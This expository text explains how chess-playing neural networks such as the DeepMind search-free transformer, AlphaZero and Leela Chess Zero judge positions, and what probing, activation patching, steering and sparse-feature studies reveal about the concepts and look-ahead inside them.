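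They trained networks to predict these estimates from the position and the move alone. The largest, with 270 million weights, divides the scale from 0 to 100 per cent into 128 equal steps and gives each step a probability. Its estimate is the average of the steps, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a probability of one half at 60 per cent and one half at 70 per cent would give an estimate of 65 per cent. The program estimates each legal move this way and plays the one with the highest estimate, without working through the opponent's replies.

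The network reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. It also got every move right in 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.3 per cent of the puzzle positions had appeared in the training data, so the network could not have done this by remembering positions. It must be able to tell which differences between similar positions matter, a step that the Dreyfuses' theory did not explain.

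The network's rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people tend to resign lost positions while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do.

The network reached its rating of 2895 with a little outside help. Its input is only the current position, so the researchers added a check for positions about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. The network also sometimes failed to finish off a game it was winning. In training, every forced checkmate had counted as a 100 per cent chance of winning, so a mate in three scored no higher than a mate in five, and the network could drift from one plan to another. When its five best moves all had estimates above 99 per cent, the researchers checked with Stockfish and,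 if its evaluation agreed, played Stockfish's move. This affected only positions that the network had all but won.

Ruoss and colleagues compared the network with other programs in a tournament that included Leela and AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose design Leela follows. Both normally use their networks to guide a search, but they can also skip the search and choose a move by evaluating the position after each legal move.

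| Program | Search? | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, evaluation only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 9 million weights | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million weights | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, evaluation only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| AlphaZero, 400 search steps per move | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
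| Leela, 400 search steps per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

Leela's network was about 120 points stronger than the largest network from Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind. A newer Leela-type network from Monroe and Chalmers, with about 240 million weights, was also stronger. On a scale that puts the DeepMind network at 2299, it reached 2385 when it evaluated the position after every legal move. It reached 2347 when it played the move it gave the highest probability, which took about a thirtieth of the DeepMind network's computation. These search-free ratings are from 2024 and come from matches between programs, so they cannot be compared with human players' ratings.

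Search still makes a large difference. Leela gained 440 points from 400 search steps, so its evaluation alone would score about 7 per cent against the full program. The DeepMind network was also about 400 points weaker than the version of Stockfish used to train it.

Even so, these networks play much better than one would expect if chess skill lay mainly in search, and far better than CHUMP, which also played without look-ahead. A network may still look ahead somewhat within its layers, although nobody programmed it to. Ruoss and colleagues found that networks with more layers played better, up to about 16 layers. The extra layers could be looking further ahead, but they could also be recognising more complicated patterns.

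### Could someone still write it down?

A trained evaluator can contain skill that nobody had managed to put into a formula. The programmers had expert help, and those working on Stockfish could test every small change in thousands of games, but they still did not find whatever gave the first network its 90-point advantage.

Human experts may not judge positions in the same way. Woolsey thought that TD-Gammon learned from experience much as people do, but these networks need a vast amount of experience. Monroe and Chalmers trained their largest one on 500 million games, which would take a person playing twenty games a day about 68,000 years. Masters must learn more from each game, perhaps because they also read explanations, work out why they lost and apply ideas from one position to another.

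The programmers' failure does not prove that no written version exists, either, because the early Stockfish networks learned from one. According to Ruoss and colleagues, Stockfish's network learned from the estimates of an earlier version that used human chess heuristics, and *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* adds that these estimates came from a search of moderate depth. People had written both the formula and the search, and anyone could read them. The network learned to produce similar estimates immediately. The written procedure was too slow to run at the end of every line, and nobody had written a formula that did as well without the search.

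The network's weights are also a complete written description of its judgement, though not one that a person could use. At fifty to a page, the 270 million weights of the DeepMind network would fill 5.4 million pages, while a chess master's supposed 50,000 chunks would fill a thousand. But the number of weights is a poor guide to how much there is to describe. Monroe and Chalmers also trained a network with only 6 million weights. Without search, it reached a rating of 2105, higher than that of the DeepMind network with 9 million weights, because its design was better suited to how chess pieces move. Shorter descriptions may therefore be possible, but nobody knows how short they could be.

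Part of the judgement can sometimes be stated as a short rule that any backgammon player can follow, such as "With a 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1, split your back checkers." This rule covers only three opening rolls and leaves out why the move is good. But interviewing the experts of 1990 would not have produced it, because nearly all of them would have recommended the opposite.

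## AlphaZero: chess concepts found in a self-taught network and taught to grandmasters

Backgammon players learned a better opening from TD-Gammon by studying the moves it rated highest. Researchers searched inside the network of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, for the ideas behind its moves, and later tried to teach some of them to leading grandmasters.

AlphaZero's network outputs a policy, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value, which estimates how the game will end. A search uses both to decide which lines to explore. Like TD-Gammon, AlphaZero starts with random weights and learns by playing against itself, but it takes 800 search steps per move. Because the search looks ahead, its choice is usually a little better than the network's first guess. Training therefore adjusts the weights to bring the policy closer to the search's choices and the value closer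 to the actual result. The improved network then guides the search in later games. AlphaZero gets the rules of chess but no human games or advice, so it can't have copied any human ideas that turn up in its network.

### Reading a concept from the network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained AlphaZero for a million steps and searched saved copies of its network for about 200 concepts. Many of these were terms in the hand-written evaluation of Stockfish 8, an older version of that program. One was king safety, which Stockfish scores based on the number and type of pieces attacking the squares around the king and how well the king's pawns shelter it.

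The researchers calculated the difference between the two sides' king-safety scores in 100,000 positions from human games. They ran the same positions through AlphaZero's network and recorded the output of one layer, which consists of 16,384 numbers, or *activations*, 256 for each square of the board. They then fitted a *probe*, a small model that predicts the concept from the activations z₁, z₂ and so on:

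king safety ≈ b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄

This method closely resembles Goldberg's models of clinicians, with activations in place of questionnaire scores and Stockfish in place of the clinician. Unlike Goldberg's method, it used a penalty that pushed most of the linear model's weights to zero. AlphaZero's own weights stayed fixed.

The researchers tested each probe on 30,000 other positions. For concepts with a numerical score, they used r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average score. Suppose three positions have scores of 0, 1 and 2, and the probe predicts 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Its squared errors add up to 0.5. Predicting the average, 1, every time would give squared errors that add up to 2, so r² is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75.

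McGrath and colleagues chose a weighted sum as their probe because it is a weak model. The position contains everything needed to work out king safety, so a more powerful probe might calculate it on its own. If a weighted sum can recover king safety from layer 10 but not from the input, the layers in between must have done most of the computation.

The researchers fitted a separate probe for every concept, layer and saved copy of the network. They plotted the probes' accuracy for each concept as a surface over layer and training step, which they called a *what-when-where plot*. For many concepts, accuracy was low in the untrained network and began to rise after about 32,000 training steps. It also increased over the first ten or so layers.

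Probes did well on some surprisingly complex concepts. From layer 10 onwards, after 64,000 steps, they predicted Stockfish's total score with an r² above 0.75. They could also detect whether a player was in check, could capture the enemy queen or faced checkmate on the opponent's next move. But they could barely predict how many of a player's pawns stood on squares of the same colour as that player's bishop, and for a few concepts they did no better than chance.

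A low score does not prove that the network lacks a concept. Many of the failures involved pawns, which are spread over many squares, and the penalty limited the probe to a few activations. The network may also represent the concept differently. Stockfish's score for threats combines a list of threats with a weight for each one, and AlphaZero may weight them differently. The journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), notes that the match with Stockfish's threats score first improved and then got worse as AlphaZero became stronger.

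In twelve of the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off, it favoured White much more than Stockfish did. White could take Black's queen in all twelve, and most were probably halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's formula can ignore unfinished exchanges because its search plays them out before using the formula, but AlphaZero's network has to allow for them.

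### How piece values emerged

To find out how the concepts relate to AlphaZero's judgement, McGrath and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicted the network's evaluation of a position from the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After about 128,000 training steps, the formula's weights had settled close to the piece values that beginners learn, which nobody had given AlphaZero. In those values, a knight or bishop is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine.

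They then fitted a formula with six of Stockfish's broader terms. Material began to matter after about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility after about 32,000. Space, which measures how many safe squares a side has in the centre, began to matter late and never mattered much.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, reached similar conclusions by studying matches between copies of AlphaZero from different stages of training, before he saw the other results. He thought the copy from step 32,000 beat the one from step 16,000 because it understood the value of the pieces, and the copy from step 64,000 beat the one from step 32,000 mainly because it understood king safety better.

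The piece values are a rule fitted to AlphaZero's judgement. They are averages, so they can be badly wrong in a particular position, as they were for the white pawn that helped Black trap a rook. We also can't predict a network's moves just from knowing which concepts it has learned. When the researchers repeated the training, concepts developed in much the same way. But in the Ruy Lopez, a popular opening, the networks from two training runs gave one of Black's replies a probability of about 90 per cent, while those from two other runs gave nearly as much to a different reply. Opening theory rates the two replies about equally.

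### What a probe cannot show

A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. AlphaZero's network has to keep track of where the pieces are, if only to avoid illegal moves, so a probe can count a player's pawns from any layer whether or not their number affects the network's evaluation. A probe can also detect something that is merely correlated with the concept. In human games a castled king is usually safe, so a probe that used only the king's position might predict king safety quite well. Testing it on new positions would not reveal the problem, because castled kings are usually safe in those too.

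McGrath and colleagues raised this objection themselves, writing that their method measures correlation, not causation, and that they could not tell whether a probe had found the concept or something related to it. The usual test is to change the concept and see whether the network's output changes, but in chess it is hard to change one concept without changing others. For example, moving an attacked queen to safety exposes the king if the queen was shielding it from check. Changing the activations directly avoids this problem, but it may put the network into a state that never occurs in play, where its output means little.

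The 2021 study is best read as an early result. In the preprint, the researchers said they could "reliably reconstruct" many human concepts from the network. In the journal version, they softened this claim to "at least in part". They examined the network without its search and could look only for concepts that people had already named and programmed. Researchers have since run causal experiments inside Leela's network, and some of the same DeepMind team went on to look for concepts that had no names.

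### Finding concepts without names

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) defines a concept as a "unit of knowledge", meaning it helps with some task and contains nothing superfluous. The paper represents a concept in the network as a *sparse direction*, a list of weights, mostly zero, on a layer's activations.

To find one, they start with a position in which AlphaZero's final version and a version 75 Elo points weaker prefer different moves, so that the right move is probably something AlphaZero learned late. They take the line of play that the search prefers and several lines that it rejects. They assume that some concept is more strongly present along the preferred line, and look for the sparsest direction v that satisfies

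v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Here z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line, z⁻ for those along a rejected one, and the dot for a weighted sum. Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values of (2, 5, 1) in the preferred line and (4, 3, 1) in the rejected one. The direction (0, 1, 0) would do, because it gives 5 for the first and 3 for the second. A further condition has to exclude a direction made up entirely of zeros, which would satisfy the inequality trivially. To find a concept that the preferred line avoids, such as the loss of a piece, they reverse the inequality.

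Because the network has thousands of activations, this method will nearly always find some direction, but that direction may fit only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore kept only concepts that they could teach to another network. For each concept they collected *prototypes*, other positions in which the preferred line scores higher on the same direction. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's choice of move in fewer than a fifth of these positions. They trained it to imitate the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. A student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

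They also wanted concepts that were new to people. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, and found the main directions in which the activations varied within each set. A concept passed if combinations of the directions from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately than combinations of those from human games. This removed another 27.1 per cent, leaving about 17 of every thousand candidates after both stages.

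"New" here means more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, so a grandmaster may already know a "new" idea well but rarely get a chance to play it. The players who later took part in the study called some of AlphaZero's moves "something new" and "not natural", but one said that a plan, though strong, was still within the human perspective.

Schut and colleagues also partly answered the objection to probes. They added a little of a concept's direction to the network's activations and found that this could help it solve more puzzles on the same theme, especially when the direction had predicted the concept well. This is evidence that the network uses such directions to choose its moves. But the puzzles covered familiar strategic themes with known solutions, so the test does not show that the new concepts have the same effect.

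### Four grandmasters

The pupils were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player studied three or four concepts at home, and each test had four puzzles per concept. The players first spent about two hours choosing moves and writing down their thoughts. They then spent an hour reviewing the same positions with AlphaZero's main lines of play. Finally, they had two hours for new positions that illustrated the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's notes gave the wrong reason for it.

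The preprint gives the scores without names, as percentages. The numbers of puzzles follow from the design.

| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's lines | After, on new positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

The four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. All of them improved, though one by only one puzzle, and the study had no control group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and the players may have learned what kind of answer to expect. A player who notices that AlphaZero often prefers a quiet, surprising move to an obvious attack can score better without grasping any particular concept. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's lines in unrelated positions before taking the final test. The researchers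 made this comparison for the student networks but not for the grandmasters.

The scoring adds further doubt, because Schut and colleagues did not require AlphaZero's move to be clearly better than the alternatives. In one puzzle AlphaZero forced an immediate draw, and a grandmaster objected that a person would keep playing, at no risk, in case the opponent made a mistake. The scores may also understate what the players learned, since in the final test they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, says the results "suggest" an improvement, which is more accurate than the preprint's "show".

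It is also hard to say what the players learned. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square, e3. AlphaZero first put it on g5, where a black pawn could drive it away by advancing to h6, and only then retreated to e3. The detour gains nothing immediately, but the pawn's advance leaves a weakness near the black king, which in one line lets White sacrifice the queen. Provoking a pawn in this way is an old idea. In another puzzle on the same concept, White improves the queen's position and then advances a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and in two of four afterwards.

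Schut and colleagues describe this concept as a mixture of improving one's own pieces, restricting the opponent's and exploiting tactical weaknesses. That description would fit many good chess moves. In the journal version, they say that such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying. They also tried to explain the new concepts by linking them to named ones that tended to occur in the same positions. This concept's strongest links were to space and to the recapture of pieces. But 29 per cent of all possible links were present in the whole network, so a link to "space" does little to distinguish one concept from another.

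The lesson on another concept, which involved giving up material for space, apparently failed. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but not in a similar one afterwards.

### Describing an intuition or training another

Nobody explained the concepts to the grandmasters in words. Schut and colleagues accept that people may need new language to learn what a machine knows. They say they avoided this problem by relying on the players' ability to find patterns in examples. This leaves open whether they described part of AlphaZero's intuition or only trained a similar one in the players.

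The student network learned the concept by imitating AlphaZero's choices. Watching it learn would show that the concept could be taught, but not what the concept was. The grandmasters' lesson followed the same plan.

People, however, get more from an example than a network does. Four positions would teach a beginner very little, so a grandmaster who learned from them must have connected them with ideas they already had. AlphaZero's lines also give reasons of a kind, by showing what goes wrong after the natural move. The grandmaster who had missed the bishop's detour could explain afterwards, in ordinary chess language, that the pawn on h6 would help White open lines with a pawn advance. The players could explain individual positions in this way, but nobody produced a sentence that covered all the positions belonging to one concept and told a player when to use it.

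The sparse direction is a description in a limited sense. It is written down, and a program can use it to find new examples, but it applies only to AlphaZero's activations and means nothing to a player. It was useful to people mainly for choosing what they should study.

Examples can still lead to a description, as when Biederman and Shiffrar worked out the rule for sexing chicks from photographs an expert had marked. A grandmaster who had learned one of AlphaZero's concepts could write down what to look for, and other grandmasters could try the test positions after reading only that. If they did better than players who had read nothing, the words would have conveyed at least part of the intuition. If only those who had studied example positions improved, the concept would have passed from one trained evaluator to another without anyone being able to describe it.

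## Leela Chess Zero: rules of thumb and look-ahead inside a trained network

Probes found many familiar chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, but to learn whether a network uses the concepts it contains, researchers have to change something inside it and check whether its choice of move changes. Much of this work uses Leela Chess Zero, because anyone can download its network and alter it. The network plays very well even without a search, and researchers have found evidence that it does this both by using a large collection of rules of thumb and by looking ahead within its layers.

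### Looking for the third move

A network could play a good knight fork without look-ahead, because a fork makes a recognisable shape on the board. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues therefore looked for positions where recognising shapes would not be enough. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move, and removed those that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve. They also removed those that Leela itself got wrong, since there is no reason to expect a network to represent a winning line it misses. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

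In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Counting each player's turn separately, these are the first, second and third moves. If the network looks ahead, something inside it should represent the rook's move to h4 before the network chooses the knight's move to g6.

Leela's network is a *transformer*, the same general design as a language model. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares and updates them in 15 layers. In each layer, attention heads pass information between squares, and then a *feed-forward* step processes each square on its own. The final score for a move depends only on the activations of two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might store future moves in the same way, in the activations of the squares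 those moves involve.

To test this, they used *activation patching*. They made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, and ran both versions through the network. Then they reran the original position, replacing one square's activations in one layer with those from the changed position. If the winning move became much less probable, that square must have held information the network needed. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's output but barely affected the weaker network's, so that the test would isolate what Leela could do and the weaker network could not.

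In the early layers, the square with the changed piece mattered most, because nothing else was different yet. In the last layers, the landing square of the first move mattered most, because the network computes the move's score from it. But in the middle layers, the landing square of the *third* move became important. Overwriting it in layer 10 reduced the winning move's chances by an amount that would lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Jenner and colleagues compared this with whichever of the other 61 squares had the largest effect in each puzzle. Overwriting that square would, on average, lower the same 50 per cent only to about 37 per cent.

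Jenner and colleagues next tested how this information reaches the first move. Each attention head has 4,096 numbers, one for every pair of squares, that set how much information passes from one square to the other. In one head in layer 12, the largest number was often on the path from the third move's landing square to the first move's. The researchers set that single number to zero, which is called *ablation*. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this would have cut a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero had a much smaller effect.

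They also found that 78 of the 360 heads connect squares a knight, bishop or rook could move between. They think the network uses these heads partly to work out what a piece could do after a future move. They then trained a probe to read the third move from the activations, and it was right 92 per cent of the time in positions where Leela finds a single best line. The patching and ablation had already shown that the network depends on this information.

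Jenner and colleagues call this an existence proof and do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Their selection favoured sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original ones, the second move lands on the same square as the first, usually because the opponent captures the piece that has just moved there. The effects were weaker in the other chosen puzzles. Oddly, the squares of the opponent's reply did not matter much, although a player who looks ahead has to consider the reply. They suggest that the reply may usually be obvious.

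These experiments do not show how the network arrives at the third move, either. A human master may know "sacrifice the knight on g6, then mate on the h-file" as a single pattern that includes the last move, much like one of Gobet and Simon's templates. A network that had learned such patterns would also represent the third move and depend on it. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, weakens this explanation but does not rule it out. He found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and handles several possible lines of play, though its look-ahead varies greatly from one position to another.

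### A move from every layer

A network normally outputs a move only after its last layer. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised 2026) get a move from every layer of the same Leela network. They switch off everything the later layers would add and send the activations straight to the part of the network that scores the moves. Researchers first used this method, called the *logit lens*, on language models.

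The network's move choices improve with depth, but not steadily. Sandmann and colleagues played the layers against each other in a tournament. Counting from layer 0, layer 5 reached an Elo rating of 993 and layer 10 only 1082. Layer 13 reached 1670, and the full network, which has one more layer, reached 2268. In most layers, the ranking of the moves bore almost no relation to the final ranking. So the network does not settle on a move early and then become more certain of it.

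In one puzzle, Black wins by sacrificing a knight on g3 with check. A pawn takes the knight, and a rook mates on h6.

| After layer | Most probable move | Its probability | Probability of the winning knight move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | Queen to f2 | 24.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | Queen takes on e5 | 23.4% | 0.1% |
| 3 | Queen takes on d2 | 26.0% | 7.6% |
| 6 | Knight to g3, check | 26.7% | 26.7% |
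| 9 | Queen to g1, check | 49.0% | 19.0% |
| 12 | Rook to h6 | 51.7% | 28.0% |
| 13 | Knight to g3, check | 49.2% | 49.2% |
| Final | Knight to g3, check | 87.6% | 87.6% |

Before the squares have exchanged any information, the network mostly favours queen moves. The early layers favour captures. Layers 9 and 10 favour a queen check that loses the queen, and layer 12 plays the rook move too soon. Each of these wrong choices fits advice a beginner might get, such as "take what you can" or "look at every check". Sandmann and colleagues describe the sequence as chess heuristics of increasing complexity.

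This description needs some caution, because nobody trained the middle layers to choose moves. Later layers take their activations as input, so reading them as finished judgements may suggest preferences that the network does not show in its final output. People also named the heuristics after looking at the moves. "Take what you can" is a rule fitted to layer 0's moves, and the layer may compute something else.

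### Puzzles solved and then lost

The same method unexpectedly showed that in many puzzles the network's top move was the winning one at a middle layer but not at the final layer. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. Using Jenner and colleagues' selection rules, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if, after the first move was played for it, the network gave each of the player's remaining moves a probability above 50 per cent.

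In one forgotten puzzle, the queen can capture on f1 with check and force mate on the next move.

| After layer | Queen takes on f1 | Queen takes on h2 | Queen retreats to c8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.02% |
| 6 | 47.9% | 31.0% | 0.02% |
| 9 | 56.1% | 26.3% | 0.03% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.07% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Final | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% |

The winning move, a capture, ranked first from layer 0, but this was probably luck, because at that stage the network favoured captures in general. By layer 12 it had separated the winning capture from the losing ones, which looks much more like the result of a calculation. Two later layers then reduced the winning move from 88 per cent to 6, and the network chose a quiet retreat that loses.

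The network also has an output that estimates the result of the game. It gave the player a 1.4 per cent chance of winning from the puzzle position. The estimate rose to 99.8 per cent when Sandmann and colleagues ran the network on the position after the capture on f1, and was 0.3 per cent after the retreat to c8. In 97 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the network rated the position after the winning move higher than the one after the move it had chosen.

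The network's look-ahead was evidently still working on the forgotten puzzles, but something outweighed it. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the experiments of Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles and found the same patterns, with somewhat smaller effects. The third move's landing square still mattered in the middle layers, and a probe could still identify the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. In the puzzle above, cutting the single connection in layer 12 reduced the winning move's final probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent.

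Of the forgotten puzzles, 87 per cent involved a sacrifice. More than three-quarters of the right moves were checks, and a similar share were captures, but in 68 per cent of cases the network chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a general preference for safety. To measure it, they took terms such as king safety from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, which the AlphaZero researchers had also used for their probes. They calculated how much each legal move changed a term, then averaged the changes, weighting each by the probability that a layer gave the move.

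For example, suppose a retreat improves king safety by 30 hundredths of a pawn and a sacrifice worsens it by 20. If a layer gives the retreat a probability of 0.6 and the sacrifice 0.4, the average change in king safety is 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 20 = 10. If a later layer gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the average rises to 25. In ordinary positions, the early and middle layers put more weight on attacking the opponent's king and making threats. The late layers increasingly favoured protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

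To test whether this preference caused the mistakes, Sandmann and colleagues *steered* the network. They used ordinary positions to find the direction in the activations that would most change its preference for reducing the opponent's threats, then pushed the activations of layer 13 in the opposite direction. The network then found the right move in about 6,200 (71.7 per cent) of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, its score rose from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent. With the best setting, it solved 519 puzzles that it had previously missed, but missed 129 that it had previously solved.

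The experiment is good evidence, but it is partly circular. The steering makes risky moves more probable, and most of these puzzles have risky solutions, so some improvement was likely whatever had caused the mistakes. Pushing the activations in random directions helped far less, which shows that the direction matters. However, steering with several concepts unrelated to safety also helped a little, and Sandmann and colleagues do not know how the network implements its preference. The rule that the last layers prefer safe moves is therefore useful and has some causal support, but its exact form is unknown.

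The network's preference for safety is a heuristic in the ordinary sense, since it is usually right and fails in positions that rarely come up. The last layer, where the network most often drops the right move, also raises its rating by 600 points, which means the layer before it would score only about 3 per cent against the full network.

The network's training targets would not have taught it these mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela's network learns to match on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93 per cent of its visits went to the winning move. The positions had most likely never come up in training, so the network applied a preference that had worked well in other positions. During a real game, the search usually finds the winning move anyway, but it takes longer because the network steers it towards the wrong moves.

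### Writing a rule for each feature

"Prefers safety" describes a tendency of the whole network. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tried to describe the individual parts of a larger Leela network. This is difficult because a single unit usually responds to several unrelated things, so a list of what each unit does would be unreadable.

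They therefore trained substitutes for the attention and feed-forward steps in every layer. Each substitute contains 16,384 features, but only the 30 most active may contribute on any square. For the feed-forward step, the output for a square is then a short sum:

output ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a₃₀d₃₀

Here each a is how active a feature is, each d is the fixed direction the feature adds to the network's activations, and b is a constant. The substitute has to match the original step's output as closely as possible. Because only a few features may contribute at once, each one tends to specialise. Three chess players rated how consistently features responded to the same kind of thing, from 1 to 5. The features averaged 4.15 for the feed-forward step and 3.73 for attention, compared with 2.05 for the network's own feed-forward units.

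Lin and colleagues then wrote rules for some features and tested the rules on positions from ordinary games. *Precision* is the share of the feature's active squares that satisfy the rule. *Recall* is the share of squares satisfying the rule where the feature is active.

| What the feature seems to detect | Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| An enemy knight | An enemy knight stands on the square | 100% | 100% |
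| A threat of check along a file | An enemy rook or queen could give check there within two moves, with at most two pieces in the way | 98.3% | 39.5% |
| A check that costs a rook or queen | The player's rook or queen stands there and is the victim of a skewer | 71.5% | 11.6% |

The first rule fully describes when its feature is active, but the third is much less complete. A skewer attacks one piece, here the king, and forces it to move, exposing another piece behind it. If 1,000 squares satisfied the third rule, the feature would be active on 116 of them and on about 46 others, so the rule would predict activity about six times too often. The rule gives a fair idea of what the feature is about but leaves out most of what determines when it is active.

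Lin and colleagues think that such rules are too coarse because the network splits one human concept among several features. For example, one feature might respond to skewers along a file and another to skewers along a diagonal. This is plausible, and a precision of 71.5 per cent is far better than chance for a rare pattern like a skewer. But the rule is an incomplete description until someone finds the missing conditions.

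High precision can also be misleading when a rule is broad. One attention feature was active only on squares of the same colour as the player's own king's square. This rule, which half the board satisfies, had a precision of 100 per cent but a recall of 8.6 per cent. A feature that responded only to the king's own square would also have perfect precision under this rule, but the rule would describe it poorly.

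Lin and colleagues chose the 21 features in the published table because they could interpret them. The network's 15 layers have 491,520 features in total, counting both kinds. Some of the others may be just as clear, but Lin and colleagues report that some remain hard to interpret and that language models could not reliably label the features. The 21 rules prove that readable rules exist inside the network, but we can't infer from them what share of it is readable.

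### How a pawn hid a checkmate

Researchers can learn more about features by changing them and watching the result. Lin and colleagues did this in a position where White's queen, protected by a bishop on d3, can give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8 per cent, lower than the 35.8 per cent it gave a pawn capture with check.

Lin and colleagues found three features that carry information about the bishop's control from d3 to h7. Cutting those connections lowered the probability of the mating move to 23.4 per cent, and pushing the three features strongly in the opposite direction lowered it to 0.7 per cent. Another feature marks squares that an enemy rook protects along its row. When the researchers copied its activity onto h7, as if a rook protected the pawn, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3 per cent. A chess player would expect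 this, because capturing a protected pawn with the queen would be a blunder. The researchers can state this rule, and changing it changes the network's judgement, so it is a causal rule.

White also has a pawn on g2 that plays no part in the checkmate. When Lin and colleagues removed it from the board, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7 per cent. When they instead left the pawn there and switched off one feature on its square, the probability rose to 90.6 per cent. The rule for that feature is simply "one of the player's own pawns stands here", and it has a precision and recall of 100 per cent.

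Lin and colleagues trace the effect through later features that deal with queen exchanges and threats to White's king. They conclude that the network gave too much weight to defence, which resembles what Sandmann and colleagues found in the forgotten puzzles. But the later steps in their explanation have small effects. Steering the queen-exchange feature raised the mating move's probability by less than four percentage points, compared with 62 for switching off the pawn feature. Most of the pawn's influence must therefore come through steps they have not described. They chose this position because it made a good illustration, so it can't show how often the network makes this kind of mistake.

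### Positions that never come up

Another way to find out what rules a network has learned is to give it positions unlike any in its training. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of 270 million weights to copy Stockfish's choices, following the work of Ruoss and colleagues. They removed every training position in which a player had an extra piece from pawn promotion, such as a second queen, or two bishops on same-coloured squares. They then tested the network on such positions and some stranger ones, without restricting it to legal moves.

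| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Ordinary positions from games | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-colour bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Positions from games with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to fifteen knights and four rooks against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

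The network nearly always moved legally, even on boards crowded with knights. It could not have done this by remembering positions, so it must have learned how the pieces move in a fairly general form. Its only illegal moves in the unusual puzzles involved *pinned* pieces, which cannot move without exposing their own king to check. It made four such mistakes in 342 positions that had a pinned piece.

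The quality of its moves fell more, but the last column exaggerates the difference. A starting position has many good moves, and a player with three queens can often win in several ways, so a move can differ from Stockfish's first choice and still be good. Complete games are a fairer test. In ordinary chess, the network finished a tournament ahead of three of five weakened versions of Stockfish. In Chess960, where the pieces behind the pawns start in shuffled order, it finished ahead of only one.

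On Lichess, against both people and programs, it was rated about the same in both games (1550 and 1571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people are disadvantaged in Chess960 too, because they rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings, while Stockfish searches the same way from any position. This fits the finding that players remember real chess positions less well after someone shifts or mirrors them. Trained evaluators, whether brains or networks, seem to do best in the kinds of position they trained on.

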